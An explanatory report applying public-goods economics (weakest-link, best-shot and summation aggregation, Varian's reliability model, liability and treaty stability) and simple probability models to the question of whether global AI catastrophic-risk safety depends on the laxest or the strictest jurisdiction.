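# Does AI safety depend on the laxest or the strictest jurisdiction? Weakest-link and best-shot structures of catastrophic risk

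## The question and the terms it uses

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build these models, and governments regulate those companies to very different degrees. A developer under lax rules can release a model that people in every other country then use. If the developer makes the model open-weight, meaning that it publishes the trained parameters for anyone to download and run, it cannot take the model back, and users anywhere can train the safeguards out of it. Safety research spreads across borders just as easily. A laboratory that publishes a way to test models for dangerous abilities, or to keep them from helping with a biological weapon, gives that method to developers everywhere, including those whose governments require no such measures.

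The world may be only as safe as its laxest jurisdiction, because AI models spread, but research spreads too, so one good contributor could protect everybody. Economists have met the same puzzle in flood defence and medicine, and this report uses their terms to ask which description fits catastrophic risk from frontier AI. Catastrophic risk here means the chance of harm so large that it reaches people far outside the jurisdiction where it began. A jurisdiction is any body that can make binding rules for AI developers, whether a country, a union such as the EU, or a state within a federation, such as California. Its rules are lax or strict according to how much they demand of developers as enforced, which may differ from what is written in the statutes.

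The answer matters a good deal for policy. If the laxest jurisdiction sets the level of safety for all, a government that tightens its own rules gains little until the laxest jurisdictions tighten theirs, so diplomacy may matter more than domestic legislation. If the best contributor sets the level, a single well-funded research programme could improve safety more than a treaty would. The answer also affects whether a jurisdiction can learn much from trying out a rule at home, since both failures and protections cross its borders.

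### Public goods and how contributions combine

A public good is something whose benefits nobody can withhold from others and whose use by one party leaves no less for the rest. A stable climate and a low risk of world war both qualify. Ocean fish do not, because each catch leaves fewer fish, and neither does a satellite network, because its owner can shut people out. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, gives these examples and finds that AI safety fits the definition only in part. Computing power, research money and specialists are ordinary scarce resources. Knowledge from safety research is much more like a public good, because secrecy or patents may hold a technique back for a while, but it eventually influences practice across the field. The paper also gives the standard reason to expect too little AI safety, which is that a developer pays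 the whole cost of a safety measure and captures only a small part of the benefit.

The public good here is protection against AI catastrophe. An aggregation rule is the function that combines the contributions of different jurisdictions into the level of protection everyone gets. Economists traditionally assumed that contributions add up, which is called the summation rule. It suits cuts in carbon emissions well enough, because a tonne cut has the same effect whoever cuts it. In 1983 the American economist Jack Hirshleifer showed that many public goods work differently, starting with the example of an island.

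Under a weakest-link rule, the level everyone gets equals the smallest contribution. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer 1985), a short correction to a diagram in the original article, writes this as X = min xᵢ, where xᵢ is the contribution of person i and X is the amount available to the whole community. The blog post *flooding and weak link game* (2012) illustrates the rule with Anarchia, a round, low island where four people each decide how high a dyke to build on their own land. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch and floods everyone's fields, so three owners with high dykes get only as much protection as the fourth has built. A convoy follows the same rule when it crosses the ocean at the speed of its slowest ship.

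Now suppose the four islanders face a disease instead of a flood, and each runs a small laboratory. One finds a cure and publishes the recipe. The failures of the three weaker laboratories do no harm, and a second, inferior cure would add nothing. Everyone gets the largest contribution, X = max xᵢ. This is the best-shot rule, and it applies most naturally to discoveries.

The difference shows most clearly when one contributor does a little more. Take contributions of 4, 3, 3 and 1 units:

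| Aggregation rule | Level everyone gets | If the 4 rises to 5 | If the 1 rises to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest-link (smallest) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Summation (total) | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Best-shot (largest) | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Under summation, an extra unit has the same effect whoever adds it. Under the weakest-link and best-shot rules, the effect depends on who adds it, and this also changes who has a reason to contribute.

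Few real cases fit one rule as neatly as the examples of the cure and the dyke. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (Cornes, 2007) treats the weakest-link and best-shot rules as the extreme cases of a more general function. Between them are goods for which every contribution counts, but the smallest counts most ("weaker-link" goods) or the largest does ("better-shot" goods). *Transnational public goods* (Arce and Sandler, 2001) finds these intermediate types common in collective action between countries, and includes dyke building itself as an example.

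Brooks's *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* raises a more basic objection to the island, which is that a worried owner can build a dyke around all of his own land, including the side that faces his neighbour. Brooks makes the island a square and splits it between two people, so that each has a coast two sides long and the border between them is one side long. The cautious owner can enclose his land by building three sides of dyke instead of two, and it will then stay dry even if his neighbour builds nothing. The neighbour gains too, because he can use the inner wall and needs to build only two sides to be fully enclosed. If he does, they will have built five sides between them where a joint scheme would have needed four. The inner wall is wasteful, but it means the weakest-link rule no longer holds.

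The weakest-link rule applies to an AI danger only if one jurisdiction's safeguards are weak and other jurisdictions have no affordable way to protect themselves. Whether they can protect themselves depends on the danger. A government can forbid the sale of a model within its territory, but it can do much less about a pathogen that somebody abroad designed with the same model, or about an attack that arrives over the internet.

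A cure protects only the people who take it, and a published safety method protects only where developers apply it. Knowledge of how to make a model safe may follow the best-shot rule while its use follows the weakest-link rule. Much of the disagreement about which rule fits AI probably comes from some people considering the knowledge and others its use.

### Strictness is not contribution

Under the best-shot rule, everyone's protection depends on the largest contribution, which need not come from the strictest jurisdiction. A jurisdiction's contribution is the amount by which its conduct lowers the risk for all, whereas strictness describes only its rules. An owner in the middle of Anarchia, with no shoreline, could adopt the toughest dyke code on the island and keep out no water. Similarly, a country with severe AI laws but no frontier developers, no large market and no safety researchers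 adds little to anyone's protection, including its own.

Conversely, a jurisdiction that demands almost nothing of its developers may host the best safety research in the world, because that research tends to be done where the models are built. Blomquist and colleagues note that some safety measures may require advanced AI capabilities, which would put them beyond the reach of a country that only uses models built elsewhere. They also observe that the gap between countries that develop frontier AI and countries that mainly adopt it leaves cooperation on safety to a few decision-makers.

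Strict rules can increase a jurisdiction's contribution to safety through the market. If the jurisdiction has enough customers, foreign developers may accept its rules to sell there, and may find it simpler to build one safer model for everyone than two versions. But strict rules can also reduce that contribution if developers leave. Fattahi (2026), in *Global Fragmentation of AI Governance and Regulation*, expects some AI development to move to places with lighter regulation over the longer term, though this is a forecast and includes no count of firms that have moved.

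Similarly, a country with no AI rules is not a weak link if it also has no data centres or skilled engineers. It becomes one once somebody there can build, copy or run a dangerous model. Open-weight release makes that much easier, because running a model takes far less money and skill than training one.

### Who builds frontier AI, and under which rules

Most of the leading developers are American. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that six companies signed a White House accord on AI safety on 29 September 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, form the other large group and release many of their models with open weights. Europe has Mistral, in France. Google DeepMind is based in London but has an American parent.

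The EU has the most developed binding law, the AI Act, which Fattahi notes applies to companies serving EU customers wherever they are based. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their market access, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*), so the rules do reach American developers.

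At the federal level, the United States relies on voluntary commitments. An executive order of June 2026 told agencies to design a scheme under which developers give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before release, with no licence required. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), discusses the order. The September accord added promises of internal controls and independent audits, and Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* calls the framework self-regulatory. The signatories have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

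Binding American rules come from the states. California's Senate Bill 53, in effect since January 2026, lets frontier developers design their own risk management but requires them to disclose it and to report critical safety incidents. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026) credits the law with inspiring similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

China has had binding rules for public generative AI services since 2023, including security assessments for services that could sway public opinion. Its standards committee TC260 has published a framework on catastrophic risks, with a separate tier for models trained with roughly 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. According to the GCSP piece, China's frameworks also call for rapid reporting of serious incidents. The United Kingdom had passed no statute aimed at frontier developers by the end of 2025. Its AI Security Institute, a government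 body, tests leading models by agreement with the companies and publishes safety research, so Britain is a fair example of a country that contributes to safety without being very strict.

These jurisdictions are harder to rank from lax to strict than the list suggests, because practice can differ from the written rules. The EU looks far stricter than Washington on paper, but *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the new powers began. American practice may be stricter than the voluntary texts imply. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three federal proposals, none of which would override stronger state laws. One would require government approval before a developer could release an advanced model, and Hashim, Irwin and Ford write that this would be "in effect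 formalizing the Trump administration's current approach". If they are right, American developers already face something close to a licence requirement, although no statute mentions one.

### What would count as an answer

A useful answer must distinguish kinds of failure, because there is no reason to expect one aggregation rule to cover them all. The GCSP piece lists four dangers that governments with very different politics have begun to name: cyberattacks, help with biological and chemical weapons, mass persuasion, and autonomous systems that their operators cannot predict or control.

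Biological weapons look most like the dyke, because an attacker needs only one capable model without safeguards, and it hardly matters how many other models refuse. Cyberattacks are less clear. The attacker again needs only one model, but defenders can use the best model available anywhere to find the same flaws, and a repair that one company publishes can protect software wherever it is installed. Preventing loss of control over autonomous systems takes both discovery and diligence, because somebody has to work out how to build such systems safely, and then every developer able to build one has to apply what that person learned. Mass persuasion may leave room for an inner wall, since a government has some control over the platforms its citizens use. These are first guesses based on the form of each danger, and evidence could overturn any of them.

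The answer should also say how strongly a rule applies. One convenient formula for the intermediate cases is the generalized mean,

X = [(x₁ᵖ + x₂ᵖ + … + xₙᵖ) / n]^(1/p),

where n is the number of contributors, each contribution is positive, and p sets the type of good. With p = 1 the result is the plain average, which behaves like summation. As p falls towards minus infinity X approaches the smallest contribution, and as p rises towards plus infinity it approaches the largest. Take p = −1, a moderate weaker-link case, and the contributions of 4, 3, 3 and 1 from before. Everyone gets about 2.09. If the largest contributor adds one unit, the level rises by about 0.06. If the smallest contributor adds it, the level rises by about 0.74, some thirteen times as much. So the laggard can matter enormously even where the pure weakest-link rule is false.

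AI safety has no agreed unit of contribution, so a precise value of p would be spurious, but the comparison behind p still makes sense in rough terms. We can compare how much the risk to everyone would fall if the laxest jurisdiction with a capable developer tightened its rules by one step, if the strictest jurisdiction did the same, or if one more good safety method became available for anyone to use.

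## Economic models of who provides protection

An aggregation rule describes how contributions combine into protection. To explain why one jurisdiction contributes more than another, economists use models in which each party weighs its own effort against what it stands to lose. The most useful model for this purpose is in Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding*. Varian had in mind computer systems, whose security depends on how careful many programmers and administrators are.

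### Varian's model

Each party i chooses a level of effort xᵢ and pays cᵢ for every unit. A function F combines the efforts. It is their sum, their minimum or their maximum, depending on the rule. The system then holds with probability P(F), which rises with F but by less and less. If it holds, party i receives vᵢ, so its expected payoff is

vᵢP(F) − cᵢxᵢ.

For AI, the parties are jurisdictions and the system is the set of safeguards against a catastrophe. The value vᵢ is what a government believes its people would lose in a catastrophe, and cᵢ includes delay and lost business as well as spending. In this model, a jurisdiction can be lax without being reckless, for example because its government doubts the danger, which lowers vᵢ, or because its developers are racing a rival, which raises cᵢ.

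Varian compares a Nash equilibrium, in which no party gains by changing its own choice alone, with the social optimum, which maximizes the parties' total payoff. The difference in total payoff is what the parties lose by deciding separately.

Suppose three jurisdictions, A, B and C, value protection at 20, 10 and 2, and each unit of effort costs them 1. Let the probability of success be P = 1 − e^(−F), so that the system is sure to fail with no effort, and each further unit removes about 63% of the remaining risk. A jurisdiction acting alone would add effort x until its marginal benefit equalled its marginal cost, vᵢP′(x) = cᵢ. Since P′(x) = e^(−x) and cᵢ = 1, it would stop at x = ln vᵢ, where P = 1 − 1/vᵢ. A would stop at 3.00 units and a 95% chance of success, B at 2.30 units and 90%, and C at 0.69 units and 50%.

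Under the summation rule, A pays for everything. A tops the total up to 3.00 units whatever the others give, and at that level another unit is worth less to B or C than it costs. They therefore free-ride, benefiting from the protection without contributing. The resulting P of 0.95 is somewhat too low, because an extra unit benefits all three jurisdictions and A counts only its own benefit. At the optimum, all 32 units of value are counted, so 32e^(−F) = 1, which gives F = 3.47 and P = 0.969. Varian shows that, in general, the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work under this rule, even if another party could do it more cheaply.

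Under the weakest-link rule, no jurisdiction gains by exceeding the smallest effort, so each matches the others until it reaches its own stopping point. Any common effort from 0 up to C's limit of 0.69 is therefore an equilibrium. All three prefer the highest of these, which gives only P = 0.50. A would do more, but its extra effort adds no protection unless C matches it. Each additional unit of protection takes one unit of effort from each of the three jurisdictions, so the optimum satisfies 32e^(−x) = 3. Each jurisdiction then contributes 2.37 units, and P is 0.906.

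The best-shot rule has two equilibria. In one, A gives 3.00 units and the others nothing, as under summation. In the other, B gives 2.30 units and A free-rides. A then gets a 90% chance of success without contributing, which is worth 18 to it. B's effort adds nothing to A's, so A would have to produce all 3.00 units itself to reach 95%, which would leave it with 19 − 3 = 16. Under summation, A would gain by adding 0.69 units to B's effort, and B would then have reason to withdraw. The optimal chance of success is again 0.969, with one jurisdiction giving 3.47 units.

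| Rule | Who contributes in equilibrium | P in equilibrium | P at the optimum | Total payoff in equilibrium | Total payoff at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summation | A gives 3.00 | 0.95 | 0.969 | 27.4 | 27.5 |
| Weakest-link (best equilibrium) | All give 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.906 | 13.9 | 21.9 |
| Best-shot | A gives 3.00, or B gives 2.30 | 0.95 or 0.90 | 0.969 | 27.4 or 26.5 | 27.5 |

This qualifies a remark in the workshop version of Varian's paper, which calls the best-shot case equivalent to summation and expects the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost to be the sole contributor. The two cases share an optimum and one equilibrium. But *Weak links, good shots and other public good games* (Cornes and Hartley, 2007) shows that under the best-shot rule, any party can be the sole contributor if its own preferred level is high enough that all the others are content to free-ride.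 A is content with anything above about 80%, so B could be the sole contributor at 90%, but C could not at 50%. A jurisdiction that cares a great deal about safety may therefore leave the research to a somewhat less concerned one, which would slightly reduce protection.

In the example, the rule also determines whose valuation of protection affects P. If C valued protection at 4 instead of 2, P would rise from 0.50 to 0.75 under the weakest-link rule and stay the same under the other two. If A valued it at 40, P would rise to 0.975 under summation and stay at 0.50 under the weakest-link rule.

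### Similar parties, different parties and large numbers

In these figures, the three jurisdictions lose by far the most under the weakest-link rule, more than a third of what they could have had. In the original 1983 article, Hirshleifer reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that the weakest-link rule eases the shortage of a public good and the best-shot rule worsens it. The results differ because A, B and C are very unlike each other.

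If the same total value of 32 is spread evenly, each jurisdiction values protection at 10.67. Under the weakest-link rule, the best equilibrium is now 0.906, exactly the optimum. Each jurisdiction provides one link and, if the others match it, gets protection worth 10.67 per unit. The group provides three links and gets protection worth 32. The ratio of benefit to contribution is the same, so each jurisdiction stops at the level that is best for the group. Varian proves that this holds for any number of identical parties. Under summation, the even spread also gives 0.906, but this falls short of the optimum of 0.969 because whoever contributes ignores the two-thirds of the benefit that goes to others. Hirshleifer thought his result explained why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when a community's survival may depend on each person doing his duty.

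The number of parties matters only when their costs differ. If everyone places the same value on protection, the weakest-link optimum depends on the average cost, while the equilibrium depends on the highest cost, because the party with that cost stops adding protection first. Each additional party may have a higher cost than all the others. Suppose every party values protection at 20 and costs vary at random between 1 and 5. The best equilibrium then gives P = 0.82 on average with two parties and 0.77 with nine, although the optimum stays at 0.85. Under summation, the equilibrium depends on the lowest cost, so P rises from 0.88 with two parties to 0.93 with nine.

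As AI capability spreads to more countries, it may therefore become more likely that someone finds a good safety method cheaply, but also that someone finds the method too expensive to use.

The order in which parties act also matters. Under the summation rule, if A can first irrevocably announce that it will contribute nothing, B has to provide the protection, and A gets 90% protection without contributing instead of providing 95% itself. Varian finds that moving in turn never raises protection under this rule and sometimes lowers it, and that the least interested party should go first if the aim is to keep protection high. Under the weakest-link rule, moving in turn helps. A leader knows that the others will match it up to C's limit, so it chooses 0.69 and the worse equilibria disappear. A public commitment by a leading state could similarly rule out worse equilibria for AI safeguards,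 though it would not raise C's limit.

### Liability

A legal system can close the gap between equilibrium and optimum by making parties pay for the harm they cause others. Two common rules differ in what a court must decide. Under strict liability, the responsible party pays for the damage however careful it was. Under negligence, the court sets a standard of due care, and a party pays only if it fell short.

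Under summation, strict liability produces the optimal outcome in Varian's model. If A must compensate B and C whenever the system fails, A stands to lose 32 from a failure instead of 20, so it chooses the optimal 3.47 units. B and C are equally well off whether the system holds or fails, so they do nothing, which is also optimal.

Under the weakest-link rule, the same compensation leaves everyone unprotected. B and C again do nothing, because full compensation removes their reason to take care. Everyone's protection is only as great as the smallest effort, which is now zero.

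A negligence rule avoids this. Suppose the standard is the optimal effort of 2.37 units, and A and B meet it. If C falls short and the system fails, C must pay the 30 that A and B lose, so C also behaves as though it had 32 at stake. It raises its effort to the standard and stops there because further effort would protect nobody. The same reasoning applies to A and B. (Varian's printed payoff for a party in this position adds the damages instead of subtracting them. With two parties it should be v₁P − (1 − P)v₂ − c₁x₁. The derivative he gives afterwards is correct.) Varian notes that other equilibria remain, but the legal standard gives each party a specific level of effort to expect from the others.

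One compromise is to divide strict liability among several careless parties in proportion to their carelessness. *The Uneasy Case of Multiple Injurers' Liability* (2014) argues that this can also fail, because it encourages each party to free-ride on the others' precautions or to compete to look the least careless.

These results support a due-care standard for AI developers wherever a single court has power over all of them. They apply less easily to sovereign states, which can decline a court's jurisdiction in a way that a company sued in its home state of California cannot. A country in C's position would have a strong reason to decline, because its payoff is −0.55 under the negligence standard and 0.31 with no law.

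### Between the extremes

Hirshleifer's 1985 correction describes the range from summation to weakest-link by ranking the contributions from smallest to largest, multiplying each by a weight, and adding the results. If every weight is 1, the result is the sum. If the smallest contribution has a weight of 1 and the others 0, it is the weakest link. Weights that fall gradually describe a weaker-link good.

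Using a function closely related to the generalized mean, Cornes and Hartley found that a good that is almost weakest-link does not produce almost the same behaviour as a true one. A pure weakest-link good has a range of equilibria, and identical parties can settle on the best of them, whereas a weaker-link good has only one equilibrium. As the rule approaches the pure weakest link, this equilibrium does not approach the best equilibrium of the pure weakest-link good.

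The reason is that the two rules respond differently when one party cuts its effort very slightly. In the example of three identical jurisdictions with values of 10.67, a cut under the pure rule lowers everyone's protection by the full amount, so nobody makes it. Under the generalized mean, however negative p is, a tiny cut from equal contributions lowers protection by only a third as much, because the other two contributions still count. Each jurisdiction therefore weighs a third of the benefit against the whole cost, and they settle at P = 0.72, although all of them would be better off at 0.906. With more parties, each has less influence, and in one of Cornes and Hartley's examples the level of protection falls towards zero as the number of parties grows.

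So Hirshleifer's reassuring result for similar parties depends on the weakest-link rule holding exactly. This is discouraging for AI safety, because one laboratory's precautions nearly always do some good on their own, and each government can tell itself that a small relaxation will hardly matter.

Arce and Sandler make a similar point with a small game. Two countries can each give 0, 1 or 2 units, at a cost of 2 per unit. If both give 2, each receives a benefit of 8, for a net payoff of 4. But if one country cuts back to 1 unit while the other gives 2, it receives 6.5 and nets 4.5, so full cooperation is not an equilibrium. If neither country randomizes, the only equilibria are the two in which one country gives 1 unit and nets 1, while the other gives nothing and nets 3. This is a game of chicken, in which each player hopes the other will give way. When Arce and Sandler make the benefits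 of additional units diminish more slowly, full cooperation becomes an equilibrium, but so do six other outcomes, including the one where neither country gives anything.

Under a better-shot rule, unlike a pure best-shot one, the second-best effort also helps. Arce and Sandler's example is polio, where Salk's and Sabin's vaccines both did good. In their numerical version, the leading country gives 2 units and gets a payoff of 3 if the other gives nothing. If the other gives 1 unit, the leader's payoff rises to 5, while the helper's stays at 7. Everyone would welcome the help, but the helper has no particular reason to offer it. Cornes and Hartley add that once the largest effort counts for enough, no country helps in this way and the equilibria are the same as under the pure best-shot rule, at least for the preferences they studied.

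Safety research is probably a better-shot good. A second team that repeats an evaluation or tries another method can catch the first team's errors, so the second team's work is useful even if the first team is better. If these models are right, governments will tend to supply too little of this additional work.

### Helping the weak contributor

If C is the weakest link and A has the most to lose, A could do some of C's work, which economists call aid in kind. Suppose A can supply effort on C's behalf at the same price of 1 per unit. Each extra unit of protection then takes two units of effort from A, one at home and one in C, so A adds effort until 20e^(−x) = 2, at x = 2.30. B will provide up to the same level without aid. P rises from 0.50 to 0.90, just short of the optimum, and all three jurisdictions are better off.

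However, C stops making any effort of its own, because once A is willing to fill the gap, each unit C provides only saves A a unit. Aid in kind turns C's link into a summation good, which leads to free-riding. In this example A gains enough to accept this, since its payoff rises from 9.3 to 13.4 even though it pays for all the protection in C.

In Varian's model, an unconditional gift of money to C changes nothing, because C's decision depends on the value and price of protection, not on its wealth. In models where richer parties want more protection, a gift can raise the weakest contribution. Vicary and Sandler compared money with aid in kind in such a model in *Weakest-link public goods* (2002), and Lei, Tucker and Vesely later compared them in a laboratory experiment in *Foreign aid and weakest-link international public goods* (2007). Caparrós and Finus, who survey this work in *Public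 Good Agreements under the Weakest-link Technology* (2016), report that a gift of money can leave even the donor better off when the parties' preferences differ enough, and that it helps more if the recipient can buy protection at a lower price than the donor.

Gifts can also help under the best-shot rule. Cornes and Hartley take two countries with 8 units of income each, where a country's payoff is its remaining income times the level of protection. In equilibrium, one country spends 4 on protection and gets a payoff of 16, while the other spends nothing and gets 32. If the country that expects to spend instead gives half its income to the other, the recipient has 12 units, becomes the only one willing to contribute, and spends 6. The donor's payoff rises to 24 and the recipient's to 36. A small country that worries about AI could therefore get more for its money by funding research in a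 larger country than by running its own laboratory.

A cheaper safety method is another form of help, and it reaches every jurisdiction at once. If research by A cut the cost of effort from 1 to 0.2 everywhere, C would choose 2.30 units on its own, without any aid or treaty, and P would be 0.90. This is one way a best-shot contribution can strengthen a weakest link, although C would still do nothing if it valued protection at less than 0.2.

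Barbieri and Malueg (2019), in *On the voluntary provision of "weakest-link" public goods*, reach a related result for parties that know their own costs but not those of others. In the best equilibrium, lowering the likely costs of just one party benefits all of them. Under this rule, uncertainty about others discourages effort. Suppose A thought the other jurisdictions were equally likely to stop at C's 0.69 units or to match whatever A did. Effort beyond 0.69 would then have half its usual value to A, so A would stop at 2.30 units instead of 3.00. Helping one party therefore also makes the others more willing to act, because they have less reason to fear that their effort will be wasted.

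### Treaties under the weakest-link rule

Caparrós and Finus ask which treaties would last if nobody could force a state to join or stay. In their model, each state first decides whether to join. The members then choose the effort that is best for them jointly, and each outsider chooses the effort that is best for itself. A treaty is stable if no member would do better by leaving and no outsider would do better by joining.

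Identical parties can reach the optimum without a treaty, but parties that differ need one, and without payments between members no treaty that raises protection is stable. Such a treaty has to include the party with the lowest preferred level, because that party limits everyone's protection. It also has to push that party beyond the level it would choose for itself, so the party does better by leaving. Hirshleifer's corrected diagram shows the same conflict between two people. Beyond the point where the less willing person would stop, any increase helps the other at that person's expense, even though the efficient level lies in that range.

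Payments can resolve the conflict. Caparrós and Finus prove that, with payments, at least one stable treaty exists that raises protection and leaves everyone better off. In the example, A and C could sign a treaty alone. Both would give 2.30 units, B would match them, and P would be 0.90. Before any payment, C would lose 0.81 and A would gain 6.39, so A could compensate C and keep most of its gain. B would gain 2.39 without signing.

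Bringing B into the treaty would raise P to 0.906, the optimum. But the three parties' total payoff would be only 0.02 more than the sum of what each could get by leaving while the other two kept their treaty. That margin is just enough to make the larger treaty stable in theory, though in practice almost any cost of negotiating or checking compliance would use it up. Little would be lost if B stayed out, because the treaty between A and C already provides nearly all the benefit.

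Treaties have better prospects under the weakest-link rule than under summation. When a group of states contributes more to a summation good, outsiders can contribute less, which is why stable treaties are usually small. Under the weakest-link rule, outsiders have no reason to cut their contributions and may have a reason to match the increase. An AI safety treaty might therefore need only a few members if the laxest capable jurisdiction is among them and somebody pays it to take part. A treaty among only the strictest states would achieve very little, even if it were easy to sign.

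### What the models assume away

All of these models assume that everybody shares one level of protection, but Brooks's inner dyke is an exception. On his square island, self-protection costs an owner 1.5 times as much as shared protection. If A in the worked example could protect itself at that ratio, it would reach P = 0.925 whatever C did, and its payoff would be 14.6 instead of 9.3. A would prefer this to the weakest-link equilibrium until self-protection cost about four times as much as shared protection.

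The smooth curve for P leaves out projects that are useless until they are finished. Suppose a reliable method of controlling advanced AI would require 25 units of effort to discover, and anything less would achieve nothing. The method would be worth 32 to the three jurisdictions together but no more than 20 to any one of them, so none would develop it alone. The best-shot rule looks benign in the earlier table partly because, under the smooth curve, a single jurisdiction can always provide most of the available protection alone.

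Unlike a flood, an attacker looks for the weakest point in a defence. Varian adds a brief model of one defender against one attacker, where success depends on the difference between their efforts. If the defender's ratio of cost to benefit is lower than the attacker's, the attacker gives up and the defender makes just enough effort to deter an attack. If it is higher, the defender has to make as much effort as possible and the attacker keeps attacking. Varian's model has only one target. If there were several, someone looking for an AI model without safeguards would go to the jurisdiction that guards its models least, so protection that is close to summation against accidents may be close to weakest-link against deliberate misuse.

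The weakest-link figures also depend on the assumption that the parties find the best equilibrium. Hirshleifer thought this was the natural outcome, but Cornes and Hartley note that experiments have not supported this. If A, B and C each expected the others to do nothing, each would sensibly do nothing too, and P would be 0 instead of 0.50.

A more serious omission for AI is that the parties in these models only supply protection, while the danger comes from outside, like the sea. Jurisdictions with frontier developers supply both protection and danger. A country might produce the best safety research in the world and also build the AI systems that make the research necessary, but Varian's P would count only the research. The models also don't allow a party to reduce the danger by doing less, for instance by training fewer or weaker AI systems. We can therefore use them to compare ways of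 dividing the work of protection, but not to judge whether a jurisdiction has made the world safer on balance.

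## Probability models of AI catastrophe across jurisdictions

Unlike Varian's model, probability models start from the chance that each jurisdiction will itself cause a catastrophe.

Let pᵢ be the chance that an AI system built or used in jurisdiction i causes a catastrophe over some period, say the next ten years. Suppose that one such failure anywhere harms everybody, and that failures are independent, so that a failure in one place makes a failure elsewhere neither more nor less likely. The world escapes only if every jurisdiction avoids failure, so the total risk is

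R = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

### Nine strict jurisdictions and a lax one

Suppose nine strict jurisdictions each have a risk of 1% and one lax jurisdiction has a risk of 20%. These figures are invented, because nobody has a reliable estimate for any real jurisdiction. The chance that all ten avoid failure is 0.99⁹ × 0.80 = 0.731, so the total risk is 26.9%. If the lax jurisdiction cut its risk to 1%, the total would fall to 9.6%. If the nine strict jurisdictions eliminated their risk and the lax one did nothing, the total would still be 20%.

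Under a pure weakest-link rule, the total risk would equal the largest single risk, 20%, and the nine strict jurisdictions could do nothing to lower it. If the risks were added together, the total would be 29%. The product formula gives a total between the two.

How much the lax jurisdiction matters depends on whether we compare absolute or proportional cuts in risk. Cutting its risk by one percentage point lowers the total by 0.91 points, and the same cut in a strict jurisdiction lowers it by 0.74 points, so for absolute cuts the formula behaves much like summation. But the lax jurisdiction's risk is 20%, compared with 1% in each strict one. Halving the lax jurisdiction's risk therefore lowers the total by 9.1 points, about 25 times as much as the 0.37 points from halving one strict jurisdiction's risk.

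The comparison by halves is probably the better guide to policy, because the easiest precautions usually come first and each later one removes less risk. But many fairly careful jurisdictions can together pose a serious danger. Twenty-two jurisdictions at 1% each carry about the same total risk as one at 20%.

The formula also assumes that a second catastrophe would add nothing to the harm of the first. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) makes this assumption explicitly, on the ground that a catastrophe is so serious that it is hard to imagine anything worse. The assumption is reasonable for human extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI, but less so for cyberattacks, which can happen repeatedly and do new damage each time. Where damage accumulates, total expected harm is the sum of the expected harm from each jurisdiction, so cutting risk by one percentage point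 reduces it by the same amount in any jurisdiction.

### Finding a safety method and using it

Suppose a laboratory discovers a method that halves the risk wherever developers use it. If all ten jurisdictions adopt it, the total risk falls from 26.9% to 14.0%. If all but the lax one adopt it, the total falls only to 23.5%, so that one refusal prevents almost three-quarters of the possible reduction. If only the lax jurisdiction adopts it, the total falls to 17.8%.

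Discovering a safety method follows the best-shot rule, but using it is much closer to the weakest-link rule. A method that eliminated all risk wherever developers applied it would still leave the total risk at 20% if the lax jurisdiction ignored it. A method that removed only 27% of the risk would achieve the same total if everyone used it.

Some evidence suggests that the use of existing safety methods is already the bottleneck. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) observes that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods won't be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to adopt them. *Best practices already exist*, a post on the Alignment Forum, makes the same complaint. It says that no country requires orders for synthetic DNA to be screened, and cites a 2024 rating by SaferAI in which even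 Anthropic scored only 35% for risk management. Governments may also find methods hard to enforce. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assessed countries' readiness to govern frontier AI and found more progress in setting up institutions than in technical safety, evaluation and checking compliance.

The incidents that existing methods could have prevented involved existing systems. A much more capable system may need methods that nobody has found, so research still matters. But government funding for safety research probably won't be enough to get the resulting methods adopted.

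The effect of a safety method also depends on who has to use it. A technique for training a model to refuse dangerous requests works only if the model's developer applies it, so a lax jurisdiction can undo its benefit for everyone. Vaccines and software patches protect the potential victims who use them, so a country can adopt them without anyone else's consent. This makes them much more like the inner dyke on Brooks's square island.

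### Capability

A lax jurisdiction endangers others only if somebody there has a system capable of causing a catastrophe. We can therefore write the chance that a catastrophe starts in jurisdiction i as pᵢ = cᵢuᵢ, where cᵢ is the chance that somebody there has such a system, and uᵢ is the chance that such a system causes a catastrophe under the jurisdiction's rules. The strictness of those rules mainly affects uᵢ.

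Suppose the lax jurisdiction has u = 20% and the nine strict ones, all with capable developers, have u = 1%. If the lax one has no capable system, the total risk is 8.6%, all of it from the strict jurisdictions. If it has a 5% chance of getting one, it contributes a risk of 1%, the same as each strict jurisdiction. The total reaches 26.9% only if the lax jurisdiction is certain to have a capable system.

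A stricter jurisdiction can therefore be more dangerous than the laxest one. A strict country that hosts the leading developers might have c = 100% and u = 5%, for a risk of 5%. A lax country with c = 10% and u = 40% would have a risk of 4%. Tightening the rules in the strict country could then do more good than tightening them in the lax one.

Theft and open-weight release can raise c in many places at once, which can be dangerous even if none of those places is lax. If thirty more countries acquired capable systems and managed them as carefully as the nine strict ones, with a risk of 1% each, the total risk would rise from 26.9% to 45.9%.

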